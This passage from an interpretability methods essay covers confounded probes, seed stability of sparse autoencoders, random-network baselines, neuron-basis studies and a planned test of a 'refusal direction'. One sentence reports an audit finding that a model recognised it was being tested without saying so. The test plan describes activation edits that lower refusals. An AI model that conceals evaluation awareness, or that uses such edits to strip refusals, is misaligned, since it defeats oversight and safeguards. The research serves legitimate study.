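| Method of finding the feature | Assumptions of one method | Confounders in prompts or labels that both methods use |
| Type of intervention | Side effects of one kind of edit | A direction that mixes the feature with something else |

Researchers often use the same labelled prompts to train a probe, choose a dictionary item and compute a steering vector, so agreement among the three may not be independent evidence. Suppose every harmful prompt in a set is a command and every harmless one is a question. One neuron represents harm and another commands, each with a value of 1 or −1 plus the same amount of independent noise. The steering vector, computed as the difference between the class averages, is (2, 2). The best linear probe points in the same direction, and a dictionary item for commands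 separates the classes as well as an item for harm does.

All three methods agree because the prompts never separate harm from commands, and a second model would probably give the same result. Steering might even increase refusals, since part of the added vector represents harm. Testing twenty harmful questions and twenty harmless commands would be more informative than all of these repetitions.

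### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A random seed sets an autoencoder's starting weights. If a dictionary lists the features a network really uses, another seed should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the items of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the weights that detect items and once using the weights that write them back. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

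Two dictionaries of about 32,000 items for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their items, and two of 131,000 items for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's items appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the unshared items would have seemed sound to someone with only one dictionary. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

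The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient. In the example of harm and commands, the harm direction (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mixed direction (1, 1). An item that combines a feature equally with something unrelated could therefore count as a match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 items each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an item had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. About 52 per cent of the items were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule was looser and the dictionaries were smaller, which Paulo and Belrose had found to increase the overlap.

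Stability was associated with a causal role. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable items, with four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable items still did much more damage to the model's predictions. This agreement is informative because the seed comparison uses only the dictionaries' weights, while the removal test measures the network's output.

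A dictionary item that fails to reappear in another run may still reflect something real. In artificial data, 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but items for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, too, the unstable items of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with probes, which can find different directions on different data sets because each probe captures only part of a larger subspace. Researchers should check whether the subspaces match before treating a mismatch between items or probes as a failure.

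As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable items fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable items, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Agreement between runs can therefore come from a restrictive training method or from a good description of the network.

Agreement can also come from an overlooked common cause. Balagansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that dictionary items match between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The Google DeepMind team that made the dictionaries later told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depend on this.

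### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

These seed comparisons all examine dictionaries for a trained network. Another check is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this for automatic explanations, in which a language model describes a dictionary item from passages that activate it. In the main test, the model then receives passages with some words marked and uses the description to predict whether the marks show where the item was active.

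Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each word, including repeated words.

A random network still responds consistently to each word, which probably explains the high scores. One item in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", a pattern that is easy to describe and requires no learning. Heap and colleagues could tell trained and random networks apart by counting how many different words activated each item. Items in later layers responded to a wider range of words only in the trained networks. A good average explanation score is therefore weak evidence of learned features,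 though dictionaries for trained networks may still be useful.

Gerasimov and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-2. Explanation scores could again stay high for a random network, but the share of items that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Seed stability is therefore the better test for distinguishing a trained network from a random one.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, dictionaries and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the situations, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. Similarly, someone who tests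 16,384 dictionary items and accepts a 1 per cent chance of error on each should expect about 164 false discoveries. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations of what the network computes.

A related control keeps the trained network but randomizes part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried three versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze the items' directions at random values, let the directions move only slightly from random starting points, or froze the weights that determine when each item is active at random values.

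| Test | Ordinary dictionaries | Partly random dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The first column alone is not enough to conclude that four different tests confirmed the dictionary, because a test adds little if a poor dictionary passes it nearly as often as a good one. If a good dictionary has a 90 per cent chance of passing and a poor one has an 87 per cent chance, one pass favours the good dictionary by 1.03 to 1, and four independent passes favour it by only 1.15 to 1.

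These baselines are not fully random, because each version could still learn in part. In the second, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left up to 36 per cent of its squared length free to change. The baselines show that good scores are not enough to validate a dictionary, but they don't show that ordinary dictionaries learn nothing. Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds would identify the version with fixed directions, because independent random directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity near 0.7.

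In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The features they recovered were the most frequent ones.

### Checking against neurons and other methods

Neurons don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, because they are already part of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for two inputs that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. After switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers, they concluded that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1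 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing the neurons required no labelled prompts, so agreement between a neuron and a probe is less likely to come from a confounder in the probe's training set. The two could still share an error if the researcher chose the neuron by looking at text similar to the probe's training set.

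Other groups have reached similar conclusions using different methods. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues from studies of image and language models that networks' own neurons are mostly understandable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe.

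Testing more networks has already qualified one of these findings. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of the relevant neurons in one large model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same limit on error to 23 models. Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed for each word or word fragment rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The sparsity result holds for shares, but it does not mean that an explanation of a larger model will involve fewer parts.

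Some researchers now check each finding with a second method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward a truthful description, so even a fluent description needs independent evidence. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers corroborated their audit findings by using other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Varying the prompts is probably the more independent check, because it does not require interpreting the same activations.

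### A test plan for a refusal feature

Suppose a team claims that a direction r in a chat model represents the harmfulness of a request and causes refusals. The team computed r as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A probe trained on those requests gives the same direction, and adding r makes the model refuse more often. The following plan, with invented figures, tests the claim.

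The team first lists four rival explanations. The direction might track alarming words such as "kill", or it might only correlate with the real cause of refusal. It might promote phrases such as "I'm sorry" without affecting the decision to refuse. Finally, any equally large change might disrupt the model enough to alter its answers.

People who have not seen the original prompts then write two new sets of 400 prompts, with the same mix of questions and commands. One set contains harmful requests in calm language, such as "How can I get my grandmother to sign over her savings without noticing?" The other contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" The team keeps every prompt regardless of how the model answers, so that the results don't influence which prompts are included.

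The model refuses 90 per cent of the calm harmful requests. The team will set r to its average value on harmless requests and count the refusals again. It will also ask the model to answer with a single letter, where A means that it will help and B that it will not, and swap the letters on half of the prompts. This separates the decision from the usual wording of a refusal. Before running anything, the team records what each explanation predicts:

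| Explanation | Prompts on which r is stronger | Refusals in words after the edit | Refusals by letter after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| r represents harm and causes refusal | Calm, harmful | Fall to 50 per cent or less | Fall to 50 per cent or less |
| r tracks alarming words | Alarming, harmless | Stay near 90 per cent | Stay near 90 per cent |
| r only accompanies the cause | Calm, harmful | Stay near 90 per cent | Stay near 90 per cent |
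| r promotes refusal phrases | Calm, harmful | Fall | Stay near 90 per cent |
| Any large change disrupts the model | No prediction | Fall, also with control directions | Fall, also with control directions |

For the control, the team draws 99 random directions and changes the activations by the same distance along each. If r were another random direction, it would have the largest effect of the 100 only 1 per cent of the time. Removing the random directions instead would be too mild a comparison, because in a layer with 4,096 neurons, each accounts for about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average. Most random directions may also have little effect on later layers, so the team adds twenty directions for unrelated properties, such as the prompt's topic or language.

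An edit could fail because later components restore the missing signal. The team therefore decides in advance to hold r at its harmless value in all later layers too if the first edit has little effect. It will use the same distances for the controls and report both results.

The claim fails if r is no stronger on the calm harmful requests than on the alarming harmless ones. It also fails if refusals in words or by letter stay above 70 per cent after both edits, or if five or more of the random directions reduce refusals as much as r does. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on a 20-point fall is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to hide an effect of the predicted size. If refusals remain between 50 and 70 per cent, the team will report a partial effect and repeat the tests on new prompts with the same thresholds.
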